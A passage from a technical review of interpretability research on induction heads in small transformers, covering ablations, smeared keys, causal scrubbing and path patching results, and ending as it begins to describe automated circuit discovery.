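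They had ignored the virtual heads because none of them had a large V-composition score. But 144 small effects could still add up to a large one. One can't simply set these terms to zero, because they appear only when one expands the equations, and computing every term separately would be very slow. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove them by running the ordinary model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
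2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The resulting loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output from step 2 in its place. In step 2 every head read only embeddings, so the logits now contain the direct path and the 24 single-head terms.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs from step 3. This restores the 144 virtual heads and, in a two-layer model, the original loss.

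The drop in loss from step 2 to step 3 measures what the single-head terms add to the direct path, and the drop from step 3 to step 4 measures what the virtual heads add to the direct path and single-head terms combined.

The virtual heads made little difference. When Elhage and colleagues split the single-head terms by layer, the second layer mattered most. The bug in their composition diagram didn't affect this result.

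This fits the two-head account, in which the induction head copies B directly from its embedding. But the test treats the second-layer heads as a group, so it doesn't separate the induction heads from the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar result in a two-layer model trained on a synthetic task. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output, with second-layer activations held fixed, lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

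Neither result means that the first layer is unimportant. In step 2, the previous-token head writes nothing to the residual stream, but the induction head still attends to B because it uses the attention pattern saved in step 1, when the previous-token head was working. The method therefore attributes the effect of both heads to the induction head. Elhage and colleagues stress that the analysis does not measure Q- and K-composition, though they note that variants of the algorithm could isolate them.

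### Removing one head at a time

Olsson and colleagues tested individual heads to find out which ones account for in-context learning. They define in-context learning as the fall in loss as a model reads more of a text, and measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

In models with at least two layers, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats while induction heads formed. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The one-layer model never gained much from the longer context.

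The ablations covered small models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, some with MLP layers and some without. At many points in training, Olsson and colleagues replaced each head's output with zeros, one head at a time, and measured the resulting loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens.

From the time induction heads began to form until the end of training, they appeared to produce almost all of the attention-only models' gain from context. The direct path depends only on the current token, so the gain has to come from attention heads. Ordinary copying heads are the main alternative, but one-layer models have those too and gain little from context.

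Removing most of the other heads increased the measured gain. The gain is a difference between two losses, so it can grow even when the model predicts worse at both positions. For example, if the loss is 4.0 at position 50 and 3.6 at position 500, the gain is 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 4.3 and 3.8, the gain rises to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context, so damaging the first method leaves more loss for the second to reduce.

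As a second measure, Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed while induction heads were forming, and how it changed when they removed a given head. For induction heads, the two sets of changes went in opposite directions, so removing an induction head partly undid what the model had learned in that period. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that wasn't an induction head and that developed in the second half of training had a similar effect, and this exception is unexplained.

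### Frozen and recomputed patterns

The main results come from ablations with frozen attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues ran the model once to save the patterns, then ran it again with those patterns and one head's output set to zero. Removing the output could change the values that later heads read, but not where they attended. In an attention-only model, this amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that contains the head, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation.

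Freezing the attention patterns makes no difference for an induction head in a two-layer model, since no later head reads its output. Induction heads also formed in the last layer of the deeper attention-only models. Freezing the patterns makes a large difference for the previous-token head, as the hand-built model from the derivation shows. In the table, the model's input is START A B C A and the correct prediction is B.

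| Head removed | Attention patterns | Attention on B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | normal | 0.9987 | 0.9998 |
| Previous-token head | frozen | 0.9987 | 0.9998 |
| Previous-token head | recomputed | 0.2 | 0.095 |
| Induction head | either | none | 0.2 |

Ablating the previous-token head appears to have no effect if the attention patterns are frozen. If they are recomputed, ablating it does more damage than ablating the induction head, because the induction head then attends evenly to all five positions. A occurs at two of them, so the head raises the logit for A more than the logit for B. The damage would probably be smaller in a trained model, whose induction heads can attend to the start token instead.

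The frozen-pattern ablations are good evidence that induction heads are necessary for most of the gain from context, but they don't test the previous-token head's main role, which is to affect later attention patterns through K-composition. Olsson and colleagues also ran full ablations, which let those patterns change, and put the results in an appendix. A full ablation includes the effect through K-composition but mixes it with the head's other effects.

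### What single ablations can miss

Removing one head at a time can hide the importance of heads that do the same job. Suppose two induction heads each add 16 to the logit for B, and the other 50,000 or so tokens have logits of zero. Removing one head lowers the probability of B only to 0.994, which raises the loss on B by less than 0.006 nats. Removing both raises it by about 10.8 nats. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant. Olsson and colleagues make a similar point about layer normalisation, which can partly compensate for a missing head by rescaling what remains.

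Zeroing a head also removes any part of its output that is the same for every text, and later layers may rely on that part even if it carries no information about the context. Later tests of the circuit avoid this problem by substituting the head's output on another text, which preserves the output's typical size and direction.

The case is weaker for models with MLP layers, where in-context learning can depend on interactions between heads and neurons. Removing a head might change a neuron's input enough to disrupt it, even if the head had no meaningful role in the computation. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for these models only suggestive, and they ran no ablations on their full-scale models because of the cost.

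Later ablation studies in larger models use stricter comparisons. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest copying scores and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. This controls for the damage that any ablation of that size would do.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt. The top heads of each kind overlap little, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When removing heads of one kind, the researchers therefore skip any that rank in the top 2% for the other. They conclude that function vector heads drive in-context learning. This is compatible with the result for small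 attention-only models, which concerns how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than how well it learns a task from examples.

### Supplying the shift directly

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They designed "smeared keys" to put information about the previous token into each key within a single layer. Each head mixes every key with the key from the previous position:

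k̃_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here α is a number that each head learns in training, and the logistic function σ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The first token's key stays as it is. Writing m for σ(α) and leaving out positions, the attention score in a one-layer model becomes

score(i, j) = m t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j + (1 − m) t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_{j−1}

The second term has the same form as the K-composition term, except that the identity matrix replaces the previous-token head's OV circuit. It has the same effect if W_QK matches identical tokens.

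However, both terms use the same W_QK, so the head also matches the current token with itself. Without separate dimensions for the previous token, only a small m prevents this. The next table shows the effect on the sequence START A B C A with a match strength of 8.

| Share of the key from the current position (m) | Attention on B | Attention on the two A's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 0.0002 | 0.9995 |
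| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| 0 (fully shifted keys) | 0.999 | 0.0007 |

If induction heads cause most of the gain from context, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the same abrupt improvement as deeper models, and a two-layer model might improve earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time.

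Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, and otherwise identical models with ordinary keys. The one-layer model with smeared keys improved abruptly, while the one with ordinary keys did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys improved earlier than its counterpart, and its induction heads also formed earlier.

Adding smeared keys to a one-layer model is a much stronger test than comparing ordinary one-layer and two-layer models. A second layer adds about 2.4 million attention weights and allows every kind of composition, while smeared keys add only one number per head, or twelve in a one-layer model, and only shift the keys. Their success shows that a shifted key is sufficient for the improvement when the model already has ordinary attention heads.

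The proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* helps explain why such a small change matters. It considers a sequence of the form

e_1 f_1 e_2 f_2 … e_k f_k ?

Each f is 0 or 1, and every e is 0 except one, which is a question mark. Induction should return the bit that follows that question mark. Suppose Alice knows only the f's and Bob knows only the e's. With ordinary keys, the key and value at each f don't depend on anything Bob knows. So for each head, Alice can condense all her tokens into their total attention weight and average value, and Bob can work out the model's answer from those.

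If the model could perform induction, this short message would let Bob recover whichever of the k bits he wanted. That is impossible unless the message, and therefore the model, grows with k. With smeared keys, the key at each f also depends on the e before it, which Alice doesn't know, so she can no longer condense her tokens this way and the proof doesn't apply.

But smeared keys may help with more than induction. They let every head respond to pairs of adjacent tokens, so a head could treat "Potter" differently after "Mrs" than after "Harry". Some of the one-layer model's improvement could come from responding to these pairs. Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and caution that larger models may also use other mechanisms. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) generalizes the idea of smeared keys by shifting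 both keys and values so that a single layer can perform induction.

### Testing the connection between the heads

The weights suggest that the previous-token head produces the shift in an ordinary two-layer model. Confirming this takes experiments that alter that head's attention or its connection to the induction head, because the success of smeared keys doesn't show how an ordinary model obtains the shift.

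Redwood Research ran one such experiment on its own two-layer models. According to Adam Scherlis's comment on the work of Olsson and colleagues, the team replaced the previous-token head's attention scores with exact attention to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head, so the head's deviations from that pattern hardly affected the model's overall loss. Replacing the induction head's attention with attention to the start token and exact matches recovered only about 65%, so a simple rule describes that head's attention much less well.

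Even this substitution leaves all of the previous-token head's outgoing connections in place, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's effect passes through the induction head's keys. Causal scrubbing tests that by resampling the input to individual paths. Later training experiments clamp parts of the circuit while the rest of the model learns.

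## Causal scrubbing of the induction hypothesis

According to the two-head account, an induction head forms its values from token embeddings alone. If so, replacing what the first layer adds to those values with what it adds on an unrelated text should not harm the predictions. Causal scrubbing generalises this reasoning. A researcher writes down a hypothesis about how a model produces some behaviour, works out which activations could be replaced with those from another input if the hypothesis were true, makes all the replacements at once and measures the loss.

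Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing and applied it in 2022 to the induction heads of a small attention-only model. The simple two-head hypothesis recovered only 35% of what the heads contribute, and researchers disagree about how to interpret that figure.

### Which activations the test swaps

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* represents a hypothesis as two graphs and a map between them. One graph is the model's computation, and the other is a simpler proposed explanation of it. The map pairs each step of the explanation with the part of the model that supposedly carries it out. Unmapped parts of the model count as unimportant.

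Suppose a model receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one of its components checks whether the first number is greater than 3. That component should be equally useful whether it runs on (5, 6, 7) or (8, 0, 4), so causal scrubbing can swap its activations between those inputs. If a component is unimportant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making every permitted swap with randomly drawn examples. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same.

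The induction experiments mostly swap parts that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. Each path through the model receives either the true text or one other text, so the test amounts to a resampling ablation of every path the hypothesis leaves out.

Resampled activations keep their usual size and spread, unlike zeros. Redwood Research also prefers resampling to averaging, because an average of many activations may not resemble any of them.

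Resampling replaces the true information with misleading information. If a first-layer head normally reinforces the signal that the current token is "urs", its output on another text reinforces some other token instead. Li and Janson (2024) make the general point in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that if two methods both remove all of a component's information and one does more damage, the removal can't account for all of the extra damage. A low score under causal scrubbing may therefore overstate how much the model needed the missing path.

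### Redwood's model and test set

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues studied a model with two layers, eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They trained it on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and tested it on held-out texts of 300 tokens.

The relevant heads were identified from their attention patterns. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the first layer, head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token.

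Induction is of little use at many positions in ordinary text, so the team tested the model only where the current token was on a list of suitable ones. To build the list, they compared two simple predictors. The first uses only the bigram probability p that token B follows token A. The second adjusts this probability according to what followed A earlier in the same text:

log-odds of B = ln(p / (1 − p)) + β(m − n)

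Here m is the number of earlier A's followed by B, n is the number followed by something else, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, with p at 1% and β at 2, two matches and no mismatches raise the probability of B to 36%. A token went on the list if the second predictor's average loss after that token was lower than the first's by at least a small threshold.

This filter uses only the current token, so the test set includes positions where induction gives the wrong answer. A good hypothesis has to explain both when the heads copy and when they don't. The hypotheses recovered less of the loss when the team ran the same experiments on all tokens.

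On the selected positions, the intact model has a loss of 0.160. Replacing the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 with their outputs on other texts raises it to 0.213. In nats, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85% and 81% for the correct token. The difference of 0.053 is the scale for every percentage in the induction experiments:

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss under the hypothesis) / 0.053

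A score of 0% means the model does no better than if the heads had received a different text, and 100% means the swaps did not hurt its performance. Scores outside this range are possible. To reduce noise when comparing hypotheses, the team paired each test example with one other text and used the same pairs in every experiment.

The 0.053 covers everything the two heads do at these positions, and Chan and colleagues think the heads probably do some things besides induction. A complete account of induction could therefore score below 100%.

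### The simple hypothesis

The team broke the two-head account into three claims about where the induction heads get their inputs, then tested each claim while leaving the other two inputs intact. The losses in the last column can be calculated from the percentages.

| Claim | Loss recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Values come only from the source token's embedding | 90% | 0.165 |
| Queries come only from the current token's embedding | 51% | 0.186 |
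| Keys come only from head 0.0's record of the previous token | 79% | 0.171 |
| All three | 35% | 0.194 |

The test of the keys is stricter than it may look. It would be easy to let head 0.0 run normally and swap everything else, but that would show only that the induction heads read from head 0.0, whatever it does. The team instead replaced its output at position j with

A′_{j,j−1} W_OV x_{j−1} + Σ_{k≠j−1} A′_{jk} W_OV x′_k

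where primes mark quantities from the other text. Only the content of the previous position comes from the true text. The attention weights come from the other text, so head 0.0 can't adjust them to what it is reading. The source token's own embedding and the outputs of the other seven first-layer heads also come from the other text.

Even under these conditions, the claim about the keys recovers 79%. The largest drop comes from the queries, which the two-head account assumes need nothing from the first layer. The result therefore counts less against K-composition with the previous-token head than the combined score of 35% suggests.

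### Why the separate scores need not multiply

Multiplying the three separate scores gives 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79, or 36%, close to the measured 35%. For each of the five refined hypotheses, the same calculation comes within 1.5 percentage points of the measured figure. These results are consistent with each claim preserving a fixed share of the heads' effect regardless of the other two. The method does not guarantee this, because queries and keys affect attention only through their product, which then passes through a softmax, and the loss is the logarithm of a probability.

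Suppose the simple hypothesis left out only one comparison, between the token before the destination and the token two places before the source, and that this comparison accounted for 40% of the recovered loss. Scrubbing it from either the queries or the keys would destroy it, so each test would recover 60%. Scrubbing it from both would also recover 60%, rather than the 36% obtained by multiplying the two scores, because the comparison can be destroyed only once.

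The error can also go the other way. Two matching mechanisms might each be sufficient for induction but use different parts of the query and key. If a hypothesis keeps the query part of one mechanism and the key part of the other, each separate test leaves one mechanism working and recovers 100%, but the combined test disables both.

The swapped parts can also interact. Because they come from the same replacement text, a swapped part of the query can match a swapped part of the key and pull attention towards the wrong position. The close agreement in Redwood's data may mean that such effects were small or cancelled out.

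### Five refinements

The team then relaxed the hypothesis to find out what it was missing. In the next table, Q, K and V give the loss recovered when the restriction applies only to the queries, keys or values of the induction heads.

| Hypothesis | What changes | Q | K | V | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | Adds first-layer outputs based on the current token (for Q and V) or the previous one (for K) | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
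| 2 | Lets Q and K use the current token and the two before it | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | Runs heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 normally for Q and K | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4 | Returns to hypothesis 2, but treats 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as attending only to the current token for Q | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | Adds a rule for when head 0.0 departs from its usual pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

**Average self-attention.** First-layer heads often attend substantially to the current position. Each such head adds a transformed copy of the token's own embedding to the residual stream. If head h gives the current position an average weight of a_h, the second layer typically finds

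(I + Σ_h a_h W_OV^h) W_E t

at a position with token t, whereas the simple hypothesis lets it use only W_E t. During training, the induction heads would have adapted to the longer expression. The simple test removes the extra terms and substitutes those of an unrelated token, so it isn't surprising that the queries suffer.

Hypothesis 1 restores these terms but still takes all first-layer attention weights from the other text. The induction heads can therefore use what the first-layer heads do on average, but not how they respond to this particular text. This change alone recovers 27 of the 65 missing points and raises the score for values from 90% to 97%. Most of the value-side loss under the embeddings-only claim therefore seems to come from omitting a re-encoding of the source token rather than information about other tokens. A copying matrix built only from W_E, as in the analysis of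 the weights, also omits this re-encoding.

In the Dursley example, the first and second "urs" both follow " D". A match on both tokens is stronger evidence that the text is repeating itself than a match on "urs" alone, so a head might check both. The keys might also depend on B, if some tokens are better candidates for copying than others. Hypothesis 2 allows for both possibilities. It lets the queries and keys use the current position and the two before it, which raises the combined score to 76%. The team tried other sets of positions and found that this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

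The improvement shows that the heads use the extra positions, but not how they use them. Longer matches are a plausible explanation, because Elhage and colleagues had already described a composition term that would produce them. Saanum (2025) also reports that some induction heads learn to use the tokens before the matched one, and so attend to the continuations that help predict the next token.

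**Heads that attend to copies of the same token.** When the current token is " Democratic", head 0.2 attends to every earlier " Democratic" in the text. Head 0.5 behaves similarly on most of the selected tokens, and head 0.1 does so to some extent. In the first layer, this makes no difference to what the head writes. Its values contain only token embeddings, so the output is

Σ_k A_ik W_OV W_E t = W_OV W_E t

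whenever all the attention goes to copies of t, however the head divides it among them.

Swapping in an attention pattern from another text makes a large difference to the test. Copies of the current token occur at different places in different texts, so the swapped pattern spreads much of its attention over positions that don't hold copies in the true text. On the true text, the head may give all its attention to copies of the current token, while the swapped pattern gives the current position a weight of only 0.3. The scrubbed model then receives less than a third of the normal signal.

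Hypothesis 3 avoids the problem by letting these three heads and the previous-token head run normally when they contribute to queries and keys. The combined score reaches 91%, but the hypothesis no longer specifies what the four heads do.

Hypothesis 4 recovers most of the same loss with a more definite claim. For each of the three heads, the team rewrote the output as

actual output = output with all attention on the current token + remainder

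and took the first part from the true text and the remainder from the other. If the heads mattered because of something they collected elsewhere in the text, this would destroy it. The score for queries is 97%, against 98% with the heads intact. For the queries, then, these heads do little more than write a second version of the current token.

Hypothesis 4 still falls short on the keys, where it scores 91%. Head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token, so an attention pattern taken from another text may contain an exception at the position the induction head uses. Hypothesis 5 takes the pattern at each position from a text where that position has the same status, typical or atypical, under the rule described earlier for quotation marks, articles and a few other tokens. This raises the score for keys to 94% and the combined score from 86% to 89%.

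The size of each improvement depends partly on the order in which the team made the changes. If they had started with the heads that attend to copies, for instance, the three-token window might have appeared to matter more or less than it does here.

### Vague hypotheses score well

The hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. Each claim added to a hypothesis permits more swaps, which usually raise the loss unless the claim is exactly right. This is why hypothesis 3 scores higher than hypothesis 4 despite being less informative. A fair comparison has to consider how much each hypothesis rules out, which causal scrubbing does not measure.

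More specific hypotheses can also score higher for bad reasons. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues tested a hypothesis about a sum of several terms in the residual stream of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They recovered 77% of the loss when they drew the whole sum from a single example, 81% when they split it into two parts drawn from different examples, and 84% when they split it into four. Misleading signals in the separate examples partly averaged out, which made the scrubbed model more accurate, but the team did not consider the higher scores legitimate.

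The induction experiments are less exposed to this problem because all the swapped parts come from one other text. They could still miss a mechanism that works against copying. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to a logit, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. The total is 10, so an explanation that includes only the induction head appears complete. Chan and colleagues don't expect this to happen often when the measure is loss on text like the model's training data, since training would tend to remove a component that only increases that loss.

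A more basic limitation is that the induction hypotheses specify where the heads' information comes from but not what the heads do with it. None of them requires the head to match a token with itself. If head 1.5 attended from each "dog" token to whatever followed "cat", and had similar arbitrary pairings for every other token, its queries and keys could still come from exactly the places specified in the hypothesis. Evidence that the head matches identical tokens has to come from the weights or from tests on repeated random sequences.

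### What a score of 35% means

Researchers at Redwood Research called the simple hypothesis "quite incorrect" for these heads. In a later comment on their post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that the results show induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed.

Before sharing the results, the Redwood team described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right. Elhage and colleagues had also presented K-composition with a previous-token head only as the minimal way to build an induction head.

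That defence works better for induction heads in general than for those in the 2021 paper, which the team thought were close to minimal until they corrected their composition diagram. The corrected diagram has an extra connection to a head that attends to the last several tokens. This connection resembles the three-token window that Redwood found in a different model using a different method.

Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, replied to Shlegeris that the refinements mostly clarify what the heads are matching. He distinguished this from showing that the heads perform many unrelated tasks, and Shlegeris agreed that the scrubbing results probably did not address that question. The refinements partly support Olah's reading, since an extra encoding of the current token and a longer match both still serve induction. However, the experiments do not show what the heads do with the extra positions,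 and some of the benefit could come from something other than matching.

In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on interpretability at Redwood, takes a position between the two. He expects that if only one path each could be kept for the queries, keys and values, the two-head circuit would recover the most loss, making it the best short description available. But the heads use many more paths, and he does not know whether to call the short description mostly true or only a small part of the explanation.

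The simple circuit could supply half of a head's match score and still receive almost no credit, so the 35% can't be read as the circuit's share of the computation. Take a head with a match score of 16 and a resting score of 12 for the start token, as in the earlier derivation. With one match and all other scores at zero, the match gets about 98% of the attention. If scrubbing removes half of the match score, leaving 8, the start token gets most of the attention and the match gets less than 2%.

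The percentage also depends on the baseline. For the parentheses model, the team set 0% at the loss with randomly shuffled labels. If they had done the same for induction and the shuffled loss had been 10, the simple hypothesis would have scored 99.7%. Resampling only the induction heads is a much better baseline for studying them, but we can't then compare the 35% with percentages from other experiments.

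Shlegeris came to a similar view a few months after publication, writing that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret such numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. The actual scores were low enough to make him doubt that the explanations were good enough, but he couldn't tell from them how far the explanations fell short. Comparisons between the hypotheses are easier to interpret than any one score, because the hypotheses share the same baseline, test set and paired texts.

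Another circuit gives some sense of how strict causal scrubbing is. Variengien applied the method to the GPT-2 small circuit that completes the "John and Mary" sentences. An earlier test had replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output and preserved 87% of the difference in logits between the two names. Causal scrubbing preserved 50% when he left the MLP layers untouched, and 22% when he allowed only direct connections between heads within the circuit. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

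Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. Resampling does more damage than averaging in this task because the replacement sentence contains other names. Causal scrubbing also restricts individual paths, whereas the earlier test let any head in the circuit pass its full output to any other. He concludes that the explanation is less good than he had believed based on the 87%, but does not think the new scores are low enough to seriously challenge the paper's claims.

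Shlegeris proposed using the scores to search for explanations but judging those explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. The refined induction hypotheses are well suited to this kind of test. For example, if the heads match two tokens at a time, changing the " D" before the second "urs" should lower the probability the model assigns to "ley", even though the simple circuit would still match "urs".

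## Path patching and automated circuit search

Redwood's causal scrubbing tests scored the induction heads only after tokens where induction tends to help, and errors in opposite directions could cancel. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) scored every token of ordinary web text and counted every change in loss, whether up or down, so that errors could not cancel. By this measure, the simple two-head circuit explains 28% of what the induction heads do. Part of the shortfall seems to come from a second, non-induction function of head 1.5.

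### A separate input for every path

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, used a narrower form of path patching. The researchers chose one sending head and a set of receivers, such as the keys of a later head. They replaced the sender's output with its output on a different sentence, and froze all the other heads so the change couldn't reach the receivers through them. They then measured how much the altered receivers changed the model's answer.

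Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f_0 and f_1, that both add to a residual stream:

G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Copying shared parts of the computation gives every path its own input:

G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

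If all four inputs are the same text, G_T equals G. To test whether f_1 uses f_0's output, a researcher changes x_3 to another text and keeps the other three the same. If f_1 doesn't use f_0's output, the output of G_T doesn't change.

For an induction head, the copying produces separate versions of the residual stream for the queries, keys and values. Write r_h(i) for the output of first-layer head h at position i, and let primes mark the other text. The simple two-head hypothesis then gives the head these inputs:

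queries: W_E t_i + Σ_h r′_h(i)

keys: W_E t′_j + r_0.0(j) + Σ_{h≠0.0} r′_h(j)

values: W_E t_j + Σ_h r′_h(j)

All the unimportant paths receive the same replacement text, as in the causal scrubbing experiments on induction, so misleading signals from different texts can't average out. Sharing the text also allows paths whose effects cancel to count as unimportant together, even if each would matter alone.

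The score compares the loss at each token with and without the replacements:

unexplained effect = average of |loss under the hypothesis − original loss|

proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / baseline

The baseline is the unexplained effect of the hypothesis that none of the paths under study matter. For the main induction results it is 0.702 nats per token, the average change in loss when every path through heads 1.5 and 1.6 receives the other text. A hypothesis scores 100% only if the loss stays the same on every token, and it scores below zero if its unexplained effect is larger than the baseline.

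### Refining the two-head hypothesis

The model had the same layout as the one in the causal scrubbing experiments, with head 0.0 as the previous-token head. The test data were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out web texts.

| Paths the hypothesis keeps | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head circuit | 64.1% | 48.7% | about 53% | 28.2% |
| Plus same-position paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
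| Plus a three-token window for queries and keys | | | | 55.2% |
| Plus the source token in head 1.5's keys | | | | 73.5% |

The test of the keys is looser than the one in causal scrubbing, because head 0.0 can run normally on the current token and everything before it. Its score is still lower, 53% against 79%, so the difference must come from the scoring or the choice of tokens.

The second row adds the re-encodings that first-layer heads write when they attend to their own position. For the keys, it includes what all eight first-layer heads carry from the token before the source but excludes anything earlier. The values and queries improve by more than 20 points each, while the keys hardly change.

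Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this as a sign that the keys need earlier tokens. Several first-layer heads, particularly 0.6, attend to multiple recent tokens at once. The third hypothesis therefore lets the keys use the three tokens before the source and the queries use the current token and the two before it. With the values left intact, this raises the score for queries and keys together from 52.5% to 59.5%. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well.

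Redwood's earlier test with idealised attention, reported alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, supports the idea that the heads match these extra tokens with one another. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens to the induction head's idealised pattern recovered another 10% of the loss difference. Path patching can't show such matching.

The separate scores in the first row multiply to 17%, well below the 28.2% for the combined test, whereas in causal scrubbing the product and the combined score nearly agreed. One likely reason is that replacements in the queries, keys and values sometimes push the loss on a token in opposite directions, so their combined effect is smaller than you would expect from the separate effects.

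### Parroting by head 1.5

To find what the three-token hypothesis was missing, the team looked at individual texts. They held one text fixed, averaged over many replacement texts and coloured each token by whether its loss rose or fell. One passage contains "the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival". After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. Restricting head 1.5 to the hypothesised paths weakens induction, so the loss on "Jazz" falls.

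The loss rises at the second "Newport" itself and at later occurrences of "Bat", the first piece of the surname "Batiste". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to earlier tokens of kinds that often recur and copies them, whether or not the preceding tokens match. In another text, the head attends to "Brazil" and "UFC" from many positions. "Newport" isn't a pure case of parroting, since "the" comes before both occurrences and induction can match on it. But many tokens can follow "the", so it is weak evidence for "Newport" in particular.

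Parroting needs only a key that depends on the source token and a part of the query that is always present. Its score adds to the induction score before the softmax. In the earlier example, a match scores 16 and the start token scores 12. If an earlier name gets a parroting score of 10, it receives about 12% of the attention when nothing matches and about 0.2% when there is a match elsewhere. In a head like this, parroting would mainly affect predictions where induction has nothing to copy.

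The simple circuit can't capture this, because its keys depend on the token before the source and not on the source itself. Letting head 1.5's keys use the source token, directly or through the first-layer heads, raises the score from 55.2% to 73.5%, nearly as large a gain as the one from the same-position paths. Parroting may not account for all of this gain, because the added paths allow any dependence on the source token, including learned pairings between the current token and the source.

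The team also scored the three-token hypothesis on two narrower sets of tokens. The induction subset is the one used in causal scrubbing. The repeats subset contains every token that had already appeared in its text, except the 200 most common tokens. The percentages in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Tokens scored | Unexplained effect | Baseline | Proportion explained |
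|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.432 | 44% |
| Induction subset | 0.219 | 0.907 | 76% |
| Repeats subset | 0.777 | 1.444 | 46% |

The baseline for all tokens is 0.432 here instead of 0.702, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The 0.432 is probably for head 1.5 alone, the head under discussion at that point. It can't be the baseline behind the 55.2%, since these figures give 44%.

The unexplained effect is more than three times as large on repeats as on the induction subset, which fits the parroting account. However, the hypothesis explains a slightly larger share of the effect on repeats than on the full dataset, because head 1.5's total effect is much larger on repeats. Repeats differ most clearly from the induction subset, where the hypothesis explains 76% of the effect.

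### Why the scores are lower than in causal scrubbing

That 76% equals the causal scrubbing score for a three-token hypothesis on the same subset. The exact match is partly luck, since the measures differ and the causal scrubbing version already let the keys use the source token. Still, the match suggests that much of the gap between the two studies comes from scoring all tokens on the full dataset, where a hypothesis about induction also has to account for whatever else the heads do.

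Taking absolute values can also lower the score. Suppose that in the baseline, replacing the heads' inputs raises the loss by 2.0 on a token that induction gets right and lowers it by 1.0 on one that induction gets wrong. A partial hypothesis changes the same losses by +0.8 and −0.6. The signed changes average 0.5 for the baseline and 0.1 for the hypothesis, giving a score of 80%. With absolute values, the averages are 1.5 and 0.7, and the score is only 53%.

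Causal scrubbing's signed average measures how much of the heads' overall benefit a hypothesis preserves. The absolute measure is stricter because it requires the hypothesis to reproduce the heads' effect on each token, including their mistakes. It also penalises random disturbances that leave the average loss unchanged.

Only the percentages from the two studies are comparable. In causal scrubbing, replacing both heads raised the average loss on the induction subset from 0.160 to 0.213. Losses with those averages can differ by at most 0.373 per token on average, yet path patching gives a baseline of 0.907 on the same subset. The causal scrubbing averages may have included the unselected positions as zeros, which would make them lower than the actual losses at the selected positions but leave the percentages unchanged.

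### Searching for the circuit automatically

Finding these refinements took repeated inspection of attention patterns. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a coarser search. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another, and tries to delete each edge in turn:

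1. Start at the output and work back towards the embedding.
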